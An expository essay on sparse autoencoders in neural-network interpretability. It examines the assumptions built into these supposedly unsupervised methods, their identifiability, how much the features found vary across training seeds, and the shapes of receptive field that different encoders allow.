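# Hidden assumptions in supposedly unsupervised decompositions of neural networks

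## What is fixed in advance when a sparse autoencoder is called unsupervised?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to split that activity into parts a person can understand. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks do what they do. The Alignment Forum's reference entry *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* defines them as "an unsupervised technique", and most papers introduce them the same way. The description is accurate, because nobody tells an SAE which concepts to look for. But anyone who trains one has already limited what it can find by deciding what form the parts will take, roughly how many there can be, and where in the network to look.

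### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each place in the stack, the network computes a list of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Picturing an activation as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry is often useful. In some parts of the network, each entry is the output of one neuron, so the obvious way to read an activation is to find out what each neuron responds to, one at a time.

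Interpreting a network one neuron at a time mostly fails, because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a very small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. In the image-recognition network Inception v1, one neuron responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

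The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property that the network is supposed to represent, such as "this text is in French". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of activations, and that an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by its strength. This is the linear representation hypothesis. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, but many more that are nearly at right angles. Using these extra directions causes interference, which means that a readout of one feature also picks up a little of the others that overlap with it.

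Whether that drawback is acceptable depends on how often features occur. Two features can share a single number, with the first stored as a positive amount and the second as a negative one. If only one of them is present, the sign shows which, and a decoder that can cut off values below zero recovers it exactly. This fails only when both are present and partly cancel. If each occurs independently on one token in a hundred, both occur on one token in ten thousand. For two features in one dimension, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the error of such a decoder approaches zero as the features become rarer, while a purely linear decoder always leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

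Elhage and colleagues showed that training can produce this arrangement. They built toy networks that had to compress 20 artificial features into 5 numbers and then reconstruct them. When the features were always present, a network kept the five most important and dropped the rest. As the features became rarer, the networks represented more of them, at first in opposed pairs like the one above and later in more complicated shapes. A version without the cut-off at zero never represented these extra features. They knew what the features were because they had made them, and they wrote that it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks.

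Polysemantic neurons can also have causes other than superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that a network could hold its features at perfect right angles but not align them with the axes of the neurons, so that every neuron takes part in several features. Bricken and colleagues trained networks in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and still found polysemantic neurons. To explain why, they consider four equally common kinds of text, each with its own correct next token, and a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron fires for the first kind only, the network predicts that kind perfectly and has to guess among three options for the rest, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for two of the kinds, the network always guesses between two options, and the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69. SAE designers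 therefore rely on a hypothesis when they infer from hard-to-read neurons that a network has more features than dimensions.

### How an SAE works

If superposition is the right diagnosis, the remedy is to find the hidden directions. An SAE attempts this in two steps. The encoder turns an activation x into a much longer list z:

z = g(Wx + b)

Here W is a matrix and b a vector, both learned in training, and g is a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild the activation:

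x′ = Dz + c

Each column of the matrix D is a direction, and together the columns make up the dictionary. The rebuilt activation x′ is therefore a constant c plus a sum of a few dictionary directions, each multiplied by the matching entry of z. One direction together with its value is a latent. Training adjusts W, b, D and c to make the following quantity small on average:

loss = ‖x − x′‖² + λ · (sparsity term)

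The first part is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a charge for using many latents at once, and the researcher sets its weight λ by hand. Three versions are common:

- A ReLU SAE sets negative entries to zero and adds an L1 penalty, a cost proportional to the sum of the latents' values.
- A TopK SAE keeps the K largest entries and zeroes the others, so that it needs no penalty.
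- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a threshold of its own, learned in training, and zeroes any value below it.

Researchers summarise the outcome as L0, the average number of latents active on one input.

The sparsity term does more than tidy up. Because the dictionary is longer than the activation, many different sums can rebuild the same activation equally well. Say that x is the point (1, 1) and that the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71). One solution uses the first two directions with a value of 1 each. Another uses the third alone with a value of about 1.41. Both rebuild x, so the squared error cannot separate them, but the L1 penalty is 2 for the first and 1.41 for the second. The SAE will prefer the single latent. It has no evidence that the network "meant" one thing instead of two, and some preference of this sort is provably unavoidable. (The directions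 also need a fixed length, and Bricken and colleagues use length one. Otherwise training could shrink all the values, stretch all the directions to match, and escape the penalty.)

The literature often uses "feature" both for a latent and for what the network represents. The two are worth distinguishing because training an SAE produces latents whether or not the network has features that match them. Shi and colleagues note that an SAE can do well on standard evaluations while splitting one feature of the network into several latents. The field also has no settled definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues found it hard to write a satisfactory one, offered three working definitions, and warned against becoming attached to any of them too early.

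### Transcoders, crosscoders and probes

Two relatives of the SAE keep its sparse latents but change what the latents reproduce. A transcoder reads a layer's input and predicts that layer's output y, so the error term becomes ‖y − x′‖². Its latents approximate a step of the network's computation, whereas an SAE's latents describe the contents of one activation. In a cross-layer transcoder, the latents read at one layer also help predict the outputs of several later layers. A crosscoder uses one shared set of latents to reconstruct activations from several layers or from two different models. Each latent has a separate direction in every layer or model, so researchers can compare a model before and after further training to see what it gained or lost.

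Unlike these methods, a probe is a simple classifier, usually a linear one, that a researcher trains on activations and labels for a concept chosen beforehand. To test whether a model represents the fact that a name belongs to a basketball player, a researcher collects names, labels each as player or non-player, and fits a direction w so that w · x is high for the players' activations x and low for everyone else's. Because the loss depends on these labels, the probe will not find basketball if nobody thought to label it. *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (2024) makes the same distinction between linear probing, which needs labelled concepts, and SAEs, which can search for concepts without them. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe concepts as inputs to a probing study and outputs of an SAE.

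### What the word covers

"Unsupervised" here means that no concept labels appear in the SAE's loss. Every term in the loss is computed from the activation, its reconstruction or the latents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), one of the two papers that started the current wave of work, says that the method needs "only unlabelled model activations". *Towards Open-Ended Visual Scientific Discovery with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes the same point about image models, and *From Observation to Insight* (2026) also calls cross-layer transcoders unsupervised.

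Working without labels can reveal features that researchers would not have thought to look for. Bricken and colleagues found three latents that responded to base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. The team quickly understood two of them, one of which preferred letters and the other digits. The third followed no obvious rule until they decoded the strings it responded to and found that they contained ordinary text. Nobody had thought to ask whether a one-layer language model treats such strings differently from other base64. Bricken and colleagues contrast their method with "top-down" approaches, which look for things that researchers already expect.

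"Unsupervised" describes a sparse autoencoder's training signal, not its architecture. *Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) keeps the idea of rebuilding a representation from a sparse set of concepts, but specifies the concepts beforehand. Removing this supervision would remove the list of concepts but leave the assumption that a few concepts at a time are enough to rebuild the representation.

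SAE researchers are often open about such assumptions. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (2025) labels the hypotheses behind SAEs on the formula itself. The decoder's weighted sum expresses the linear representation hypothesis, and the requirement for more latents than dimensions expresses superposition. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) traces the assumption to sparse coding, an older technique from which SAEs descend, based on the assumption that sparse linear combinations of hidden factors generated the data. Bricken and colleagues justify sparsity with a long-standing hypothesis that many natural variables are rarely active, and they acknowledge that the known examples from language models are only suggestive.

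Even the choice of encoder reflects an assumption about networks. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger algorithms for finding sparse sums but chose the SAE, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a stronger method might recover features that the model itself cannot extract. Because an SAE's encoder resembles a layer of the model, they expected it to extract features about as well as the model does. This argument is sensible, but it rests on a guess about how networks extract features from their own activations.

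Human judgement also affects which SAEs are chosen. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric to identify the best SAE but did not find one. Their first candidate, a measure based on total information, did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead used several guides, including reconstruction error, how often latents were active, tests on toy models with known answers, and manual inspection to see whether the latents made sense. These guides add no concept labels to the loss, but the researchers' sense of what a good latent looks like helped decide which settings, and therefore which dictionaries, they kept.

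SAE researchers do not seem to call their method "hypothesis-free", a term geneticists use for scans of the whole genome that do not single out a gene in advance. It would therefore be unfair to accuse them of overselling SAEs in those terms. Some of them did hope for completeness early on.

### The early hope of a complete list

In 2022 Elhage and colleagues wrote that the most promising path they saw to strong safety claims depended on being able to "identify and enumerate over all features" in a model. Failing to find a dangerous mechanism proves little if the search might have missed it. With a full list of features, a researcher could make claims about all of them. The team expected some features to represent deceit, since a model that represents the world has to represent that too. They had in mind subtler claims, for instance that no feature related to deception takes part in certain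 circuits, the chains of connected features that carry out a computation. A full list would also help with dangers that nobody had thought to look for.

A year later Bricken and colleagues conjectured that there is "some idealized set of features" which the method would return if the dictionary could be arbitrarily large. If that were true, dictionary size would matter less than it seems to, because a small dictionary would be a coarse summary of the ideal one. They took no side on whether networks really consist of features or whether features are only a convenient description. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* called a complete list of a model's features, with the safety guarantee it might bring, an "ambitious dream" and presented its results only as a possible step towards it.

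Views have changed since these statements were made in 2022 and 2023. Peng and colleagues recount that Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave its SAE research lower priority in 2025, after SAEs failed to beat simple baselines at detecting and steering concepts that the testers had named in advance. Peng and colleagues still defend SAEs, but their hopes are more modest than the early ones, and they recommend SAEs for discovering concepts that the researcher could not have specified.

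### The choices in one published SAE

Run A/1, the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, shows how much a researcher has to decide before training begins. Their choice of network already favoured the method. They used a transformer (the standard design for language models) with a single layer, partly because such a small model probably has fewer features for a dictionary to cover. Each latent in such a model also has a nearly linear effect on the output. The team pointed out that this makes the linear representation hypothesis more likely to hold there, and that the results might therefore be less likely to carry over to deeper models.

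They trained on activations from the MLP, the block of neurons inside the layer that processes each token separately. They also chose the amount of data partly by taste, because they found that more data made the latents subjectively "sharper". The table lists the choices for run A/1 and some alternatives.

| Choice | Run A/1 of Bricken and colleagues | Other options |
|---|---|---|
| Network | Transformer with one layer, trained on 100 billion tokens | A model with many layers |
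| Activation site | The 512 neurons of the MLP | The outputs of attention heads, or the residual stream (the running total that layers add to) |
| What to rebuild | The same activations | The layer's output, as in a transcoder |
| Form of the reconstruction | A weighted sum of fixed directions | Parts that are curved or have several dimensions |
| Dictionary size | 4,096 latents, or 8 per neuron | From 512 to 131,072 in the team's other runs |
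| Sparsity | ReLU with an L1 penalty, its weight set by hand | TopK, with a fixed number of active latents |
| Text | The Pile, a large and varied public collection | Text from one language or subject |
| Number of tokens | 8 billion | A smaller or larger sample |

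## Can activations alone determine the features?

Run A/1 learned its dictionary from 8 billion tokens, and more tokens would show more exactly how the activations are distributed. If only one set of features could produce that distribution, an SAE with enough data could in principle find it. Statisticians call such features identifiable, meaning that the data and the stated assumptions determine them uniquely, up to trivial changes such as reordering. If several sets of features would produce exactly the same distribution, more data cannot show which set the network has, and the SAE's answer depends on something other than the data.

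### A rotation that leaves no trace

Suppose a network has two features whose strengths, c₁ and c₂, are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one. The network stores them as x = Gc, where the columns of the matrix G are the feature directions. If those directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), then x is the pair (c₁, c₂). A plot of the activations for many inputs shows a round cloud in which no direction stands out.

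Now suppose the directions were (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), the same pair turned by 45 degrees. Two independent normal strengths along these directions produce the same round cloud.

The general calculation is short. The activations Gc follow a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance GGᵀ, and the covariance is all there is to know about such a distribution. Turning the features with a rotation matrix R changes the dictionary from G to GR, and the covariance becomes

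(GR)(GR)ᵀ = GRRᵀGᵀ = GGᵀ

because RRᵀ is the identity for every rotation. The two dictionaries predict identical data, so no sample of any size favours one over the other. They still disagree about the network. If the original directions are the true ones, a researcher who removes (1, 0) deletes one whole feature. If the turned directions are the true ones, the same edit damages two features and deletes neither.

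### What breaks the tie

The tie depends on the strengths following a bell curve. Suppose instead that each strength is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. The activations then fill a square with sides parallel to the feature directions. If we measure them along axes turned by 45 degrees, the resulting strengths depend on each other. When one reaches its maximum of about 1.41, at a corner of the square, the other must be zero. Only directions parallel to the sides give independent strengths.

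In *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, Squires and Ravikumar (2026) trace the general result to Comon (1994). The data determine the features' directions, apart from their order, sign and scale, if the features mix linearly without loss of information, their strengths are independent, and at most one strength is normally distributed. This result is the basis of independent component analysis, a classical method for separating mixed signals.

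Sparsity favors one dictionary over the other for a reason that is easier to see. If each feature is usually absent and the two rarely occur together, the activations form a cross whose arms are the feature directions. Representing the point (2, 0) takes one latent with a value of 2. In the dictionary turned by 45 degrees, it takes two, with values of about 1.41 and −1.41, and the sum of absolute values rises from 2 to 2.83. A search for sparse sums will therefore find the feature directions. Sparsity also works where there are more features than dimensions, a case that independent component analysis usually excludes. If three features share a plane and occur one at a time, the activations lie along three lines.

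Independence and sparsity are both assumptions the researcher makes about the network. An SAE trained on the round cloud would also return a dictionary, and the researcher could not tell from its loss that the directions were arbitrary.

### Why linearity matters too

Comon's result also needs the mixing to be linear. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) shows what happens when it can be nonlinear. The paper is about disentanglement, the attempt to learn a separate number for each factor behind a set of images, such as an object's position, size or colour, from the images alone.

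They proved that any set of two or more independent, continuously varying factors can be transformed, in infinitely many ways, into new factors that have the same distribution but each depend on all the old ones. One way is to stretch the scale of each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate the factors as in the rotation example, and then undo the stretching. An image generator that takes the new factors and unmixes them internally will produce the same images as before, so a method that uses only the images cannot determine which factors are the real ones.

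Locatello and colleagues concluded that disentanglement is impossible without inductive biases, which lead a method to favor some solutions over others that fit equally well. A method needs these biases to select particular factors, and those factors are correct only if the data has the right structure. Their conclusion does not rule out disentanglement in practice, since real data may well have structure that a suitable bias can exploit.

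Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, covering six methods and seven image collections with known factors. They repeated every configuration with 50 random seeds, the numbers that fix a training run's random choices, such as its starting weights. Seeds and hand-set parameters seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good models without looking at the true factors.

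Those models had ten latents, no sparsity and nonlinear decoders, so the results do not transfer directly to SAEs. SAEs have a linear decoder and a sparsity penalty, which are strong biases of the kind the theorem requires. But choosing among trained models is difficult for SAEs too, and Bricken and colleagues found no single metric for identifying the best one.

### Putting the assumptions in writing

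Squires and Ravikumar offer a way to see how much each assumption contributes. They describe any explanation of the activations as a pair consisting of a distribution of feature strengths and a rule that turns those strengths into activations. A model class is the set of pairs that a researcher is willing to consider. An SAE has a model class even if no one writes it down, and Squires and Ravikumar treat this class as an explicit statement of the SAE's implicit assumptions.

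Their main theorem reduces identifiability to comparing two lists. The first contains every way of remixing the features that keeps their strengths within the permitted distributions. The second contains every remixing that some permitted rule could compensate for, leaving the activations unchanged. Under some technical conditions, only the remixings on both lists are real ambiguities. The table shows the results for the cases above and for sparse dictionaries.

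| Assumptions | What unlimited data leave open |
|---|---|
| Linear mixing without loss of information | Any invertible linear remixing |
| The same, with independent strengths of variance one | Rotations and reflections |
| The same, with at most one normal strength | Order and sign |
| Linear mixing of at most s features at a time, with a condition on the dictionary | Order and scale |

These results assume perfect knowledge of the activation distribution. They do not guarantee that training will find the unique answer, and a model class can be identifiable even if its assumptions are false of the network.

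### When a sparse sum is unique

The last row of the table gives a classical condition. Suppose first that the dictionary D is known and each activation is a weighted sum of at most s of its columns. This sum is unique if every set of 2s columns is linearly independent, meaning that no column in the set is a weighted sum of the others.

To see why, suppose that two different lists of values, z and z′, rebuild the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Each list has at most s nonzero entries, so their difference has at most 2s, which means that at most 2s columns of D combine to give zero. This is impossible if those columns are linearly independent. In the earlier example, the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.71, 0.71) are linearly dependent, which is why the point (1, 1) had two descriptions.

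At most p directions can be linearly independent in a p-dimensional space, so the condition requires 2s to be at most p. An SAE with 64 active latents meets this bound on GPT-2 Small, an OpenAI language model from 2019, because 2s is 128 and the activations have 768 entries. But the condition requires every set of 128 directions to be independent, and a large dictionary has far too many such sets to check.

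An SAE also has to learn the dictionary, which is harder. If only one feature is active at a time, each activation lies on a line along that feature's direction. With two active at a time, each activation lies on a plane, and a single plane is not enough to identify the two features' directions. But if feature A occurs with B on some inputs and with C on others, the two planes intersect along A's direction. If A and B only ever occur together, and their strengths can take either sign, sparsity determines their plane but not their directions. Recovering a dictionary therefore takes enough variety in which features occur together, and enough examples of each combination.

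*Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025) adapts a theorem showing that k·C(d, k)² well-chosen examples are enough to determine the features, where d is the dictionary size, k is the number of active features and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k from d. For 16 features with 3 active, that is 940,800 examples. For 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits.

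Much less data can be enough in practice. In the 16-feature case, a TopK SAE trained on 50,000 examples learned a dictionary whose average cosine similarity to the true one was 0.97, where 1 means two directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. However, the SAE used the true dictionary size and the true number of active latents, which nobody knows for a language model.

### Where ordinary SAEs fall short

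The model class of an ordinary SAE does not include the condition on the dictionary, so the guarantee no longer holds, as Squires and Ravikumar note. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) define identifiability without requiring knowledge of the true features. Their definition requires only that independent training runs on unlimited data give nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same latent values, apart from order and sign. They found three obstacles to meeting it.

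- **One-sided latents.** Latents in ReLU and TopK SAEs can only be positive. To represent a direction and its opposite, the dictionary needs an entry for each, and two opposite directions are linearly dependent. The classical theorem then no longer applies.
- **Crowded directions.** Nothing in the usual loss keeps the directions of co-occurring latents apart. Nelson and colleagues proved that, for some dictionaries, any accurate encoder has an equally accurate rival that activates different latents on some inputs. Two SAEs could share a dictionary and still describe the same activation differently.
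- **A weak encoder.** The usual encoder makes one nearly linear pass, which may be too simple to find the best sparse sum.

They also proved that dictionaries and latent values are both nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, the directions active on any two inputs are close to perpendicular when taken together, and features occur in varied enough combinations and strengths.

To test their remedies, they first made synthetic activations from 4,096 known directions. Ordinary TopK SAEs trained from different seeds learned dictionaries with an average similarity of only 0.61. Allowing negative values raised this to 0.94, and adding a penalty for crowded directions and a multi-step encoder raised it to 0.999. The directions' strengths in the synthetic data could be negative, which put the ordinary SAEs at a disadvantage.

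The improvement did not fully carry over to Pythia-160M, a small open language model. The ordinary SAE scored 0.81 for agreement, the version with negative values 0.87, and the version with all the changes 0.80. That last version had the lowest agreement of the three despite having the lowest reconstruction error. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining problem lies in the optimisation. Real activations may also depart from the sparse linear pattern that the synthetic ones were built to follow.

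### What happens when only the seed changes

The most direct test of whether data determine a dictionary is to train the same SAE twice. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two TopK SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both SAEs and varied only the random starting weights.

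Latents have no natural order, so two dictionaries have to be matched before they can be compared. Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with a single latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They ran it once on the encoder vectors and once on the decoder vectors, and counted a latent as shared only if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. That threshold allows an angle of about 45 degrees, so shared latents need not be identical.

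Only 42% of the latents were shared. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the figure was 30%. Training more SAEs produced matches for more latents, but slowly. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's latents still appeared in none of the other eight. Larger dictionaries and more active latents lowered the overlap, while longer training raised it.

Some of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written explanation predicted its activity well, but the closest available partner in the other SAE was unrelated. A researcher who had trained only the other SAE would not have found it. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the loss's many local optima, and they recommend treating an SAE as a useful decomposition instead of a list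 of the features the model uses.

They also found that SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured this difference on GPT-2 with dictionaries of 16,384 latents. They called a latent stable if a similar direction appeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and unstable if one appeared in at most 5%.

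| SAE type | Active latents per token | Variance reconstructed | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 86% | 76% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86% | 62% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 9.8% |

An SAE trained with an L1 penalty reconstructs less of the activation than a TopK SAE with about the same number of active latents. It needs 91 active latents to match the accuracy of a TopK SAE with 32. Gerasimov and colleagues think the strict limit on the number of active latents is the main source of seed dependence in TopK SAEs, because a variant that applies the limit across a whole batch behaves almost identically.

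Song and colleagues, by contrast, found TopK more stable than L1. In their 16-feature experiment, the TopK SAE recovered the true directions far better than a standard one (0.97 against 0.63). They also reported a similarity of 0.80 between TopK dictionaries trained on language-model activations, but this is an average and is not comparable with the 42% of latents that passed Paulo and Belrose's threshold. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) leave the disagreement open, but they relay a suggestion that some of the SAEs may have had more dead latents, which never activate. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error.

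### Shared regions, different directions

Gerasimov and colleagues accept that individual latents depend on the seed, but they argue that the differences are less damaging than they look. In their main experiment, they trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of them. This figure is higher than Paulo and Belrose's but does not refute it, because the matching criterion uses only decoder directions, which makes it more lenient, and the model and dictionary size also differ.

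They then tested how much the unstable latents matter. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens, against 0.44% for stable ones, so to compensate they switched off four unstable latents for every stable one. Switching off the unstable latents still barely changed the reconstruction or GPT-2's predictions, while switching off the stable ones did much more harm. The unstable latents also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

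The directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a smaller part of the space, with an effective dimension of 59–65% of the total, compared with about 80% for stable latents. The main dimensions of this region in one SAE described the unstable latents of a second SAE almost as well as the second SAE's own main dimensions did. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that different seeds often divide the same region in different ways.

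Gerasimov and colleagues built a toy example to show how latents could be unstable across seeds. It had 100 true features in 32 dimensions, with 8 active at a time. Twenty of the features lay in a single plane. SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, but the latents for the 20 in the plane reappeared across seeds only about a quarter of the time. With 8 active features, the classical condition for identifiability requires every set of 16 directions to be independent. Any three directions in a plane are dependent, so the individual directions of these 20 features were not identifiable, even though the features existed. They do not claim that this explains every unstable latent in a real model.

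Their reply supports using latents that recur and making claims about a region of activation space as a whole. It also makes it unlikely that seed dependence is just noise. When they trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, so the stable latents in the trained model seem to reflect something GPT-2 learned.

It gives less support to claims about a particular latent. In the main setting, 52% of latents were stable, 10% were unstable, and the other 38% recurred in some runs but not in others. The shared region also covers three-fifths of the space, so knowing that a direction lies within it does little to identify the direction.

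Unstable latents have a small effect when averaged over ordinary text, but so could a feature that matters only in rare situations. The full list of features that Elhage and colleagues hoped for would have to include such features, so one dictionary cannot be that list if training with another seed might have produced a relevant latent that it lacks.

Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, tested more directly whether one SAE's latents can replace another's in image models. Li removed a latent's contribution inside DINOv2 or SigLIP, two image encoders, and recorded how the output changed, then did the same for the matched latent from an SAE trained with another seed. The pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change.

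Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, the layer and the dictionary size. No pair passed when Li shuffled the partners, so the passes were not due to chance. But pairs could fail even when their encoder and decoder vectors closely matched, as 208 of 512 such pairs did in the middle layer of DINOv2.

Li also tried to replace a latent with a weighted combination of all the latents in the other SAE. We might expect this to work if the two SAEs had merely divided the same region differently. For latents without a close match, the combination passed in at most 11 of the 544 to 2,048 cases in each setting. This is probably because latents can cover the same region but switch on for different inputs, so no fixed set of weights can translate between them. Li trained each SAE on only 4,000 images, and those in the middle layer had more than 500 active latents at a time, so sparser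 SAEs trained on more data may do better. Still, a shared region does not guarantee that an edit found with one seed can be repeated with another.

### Making dictionaries agree

If different random seeds produce different dictionaries because the loss permits many solutions, one remedy is to restrict the solutions allowed. Archetypal SAEs do this by requiring each dictionary direction to be a weighted average of reference points taken from the data. In reported experiments, their dictionaries agreed much more closely across seeds.

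*Ablating Archetypes* traces that agreement to every run starting from the same dictionary, which made the distance between runs zero before training. Brzozowski and Chung repeated the comparison on Pythia-160M with random starting dictionaries. After 50 million tokens, the average distance from a direction to its nearest counterpart in the other run (one minus the cosine) had fallen to about 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs but only to about 0.35 for archetypal ones. They distinguish stability, where two runs agree at the end, from stabilisation, where runs that started apart come together. Only stabilisation is evidence that the data led the runs to similar dictionaries.

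They also found a flaw in how people measure agreement. The mean of a language model's activations is often far from zero, so directions that point towards the activations appear similar whatever those directions represent. The average cosine similarity between the reference points was 0.36 before the researchers subtracted the mean activation, and almost zero afterwards.

In *Aligned Training* (2026), Brzozowski and Chung propose their own constraint, which forces the inner product of each latent's encoder and decoder vectors to equal one. Ordinary training lets these vectors diverge. On Pythia-160M and Google's Gemma 2 2B, the constraint improved agreement between seeds, reduced the number of dead latents, and generally improved reconstruction. They compare it to the inductive bias of a convolutional network, an image-recognition design that applies the same pattern detectors across the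 whole picture.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates, and built a dictionary from the latents that recurred most often. After brief further training, the new dictionary reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary SAE. Some of its latents became less reproducible during that training, which suggests that unstable directions help slightly with reconstruction.

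Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) dropped the encoder in *Beyond SAEs*. Their method, ConSDL, searches for the best sparse sum for each activation separately before every dictionary update. It also penalises latents that are active together and point in similar directions. Across 36 settings on small image and language models, the average similarity between dictionaries was 0.84, which is 17.6% above the average of six SAE types but only 1.9% above the best of them. Agreement between latent values improved more, by 13.3% over the best competitor. The search makes training slower, and the team did not test models with billions of parameters.

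Without the extra penalty, dictionaries can be more similar to each other while containing fewer distinct latents. On CLIP, a model that links images and text, leaving the penalty out raised the similarity between dictionaries from 0.78 to 0.85, but 5,564 of the roughly 12,000 latents were then duplicates, compared with one in the full method.

Choi and colleagues use agreement between seeds as a substitute for checking against the true features, which nobody knows for a real model. In their synthetic tests, how closely dictionaries agreed had a correlation of 0.90 with how well they recovered the true directions. However, those tests used data made from sparse linear sums, so the method's assumptions were correct. On a real network, every seed uses the same assumptions, so all the runs could agree on a wrong answer. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that consistency does not establish recovery.

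They compared ConSDL with a ReLU SAE on CLIP. A single ReLU latent that responded to beer-related objects in general matched five ConSDL latents that responded to narrower things, such as bottle necks, bubbles and beer in glasses. Because the number of latents depends on the method the researcher chose, agreement between seeds cannot show whether CLIP itself has one such feature or five.

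## Which shapes of concept can a linear dictionary express?

The ReLU SAE produced one latent for beer from CLIP's activations, and the other method produced five. Both assume that an activation is a sum of fixed directions, so neither can show whether CLIP represents some concepts in another form.

People usually call this assumption linearity, but an SAE is linear in two separate ways. Its decoder adds directions together, and its encoder switches a latent on when a linear score, w · x + b, is high enough.

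A decoder can represent some concepts that the encoder can't detect. Suppose a network tracks open brackets along a single direction, with a strength of 0, 1 or 2 for the number open. One dictionary direction is enough to reconstruct all three cases, but no ReLU latent can be active only when exactly one bracket is open. If the latent's score rises along the direction, any threshold that lets 1 through also lets 2 through. If the score falls, any threshold that lets 1 through also lets 0 through. "Exactly one open bracket" is not linearly separable, because no flat boundary puts all examples of the concept on one side and everything else on the other.

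Because the decoder is linear, one latent can only produce points along a ray, and two can only produce points in a flat wedge. But a large dictionary usually has directions spread across the whole space, so a sum of enough latents can get close to any activation. If a network arranged a concept along a curve, an SAE could still reconstruct every point on it, but it would need several latents, and none of them would correspond to the whole curve.

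Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) explain in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the linear representation hypothesis combines two claims. The first is that every feature lies along a one-dimensional line, and the second is that an activation is a sparse sum of features. They dispute only the first. If a feature needs a plane instead of a line, a network can still add it to other features in the usual way.

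### What each encoder takes for granted

In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out the encoder's assumptions by describing it as a projection. The encoder computes a list of scores, then replaces it with the nearest list in a permitted set. ReLU permits any list without negative entries. TopK also limits the number of nonzero entries to K. If the scores are (0.9, 0.4, −0.3), ReLU gives (0.9, 0.4, 0), and TopK with K = 1 gives (0.9, 0, 0). JumpReLU is the sum of a shifted ReLU and a step function, and the step function is a projection onto lists of zeros and ones.

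A latent's receptive field, a term borrowed from neuroscience, is the region of activation space in which the latent is active. The type of encoder determines which shapes this region can have. To respond to only one concept, a latent needs a receptive field that contains that concept's activations and no others. An encoder can therefore isolate only concepts whose shapes match the receptive fields it allows.

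The receptive field of a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. Whether a TopK latent fires also depends on the other latents' scores. If the encoder has no bias, doubling an activation doubles every score and leaves the ranking unchanged, so only the activation's direction matters. The receptive field is then a group of wedges that meet at the origin. TopK also uses the same number of latents for every input, which suits concepts that all have the same number of dimensions.

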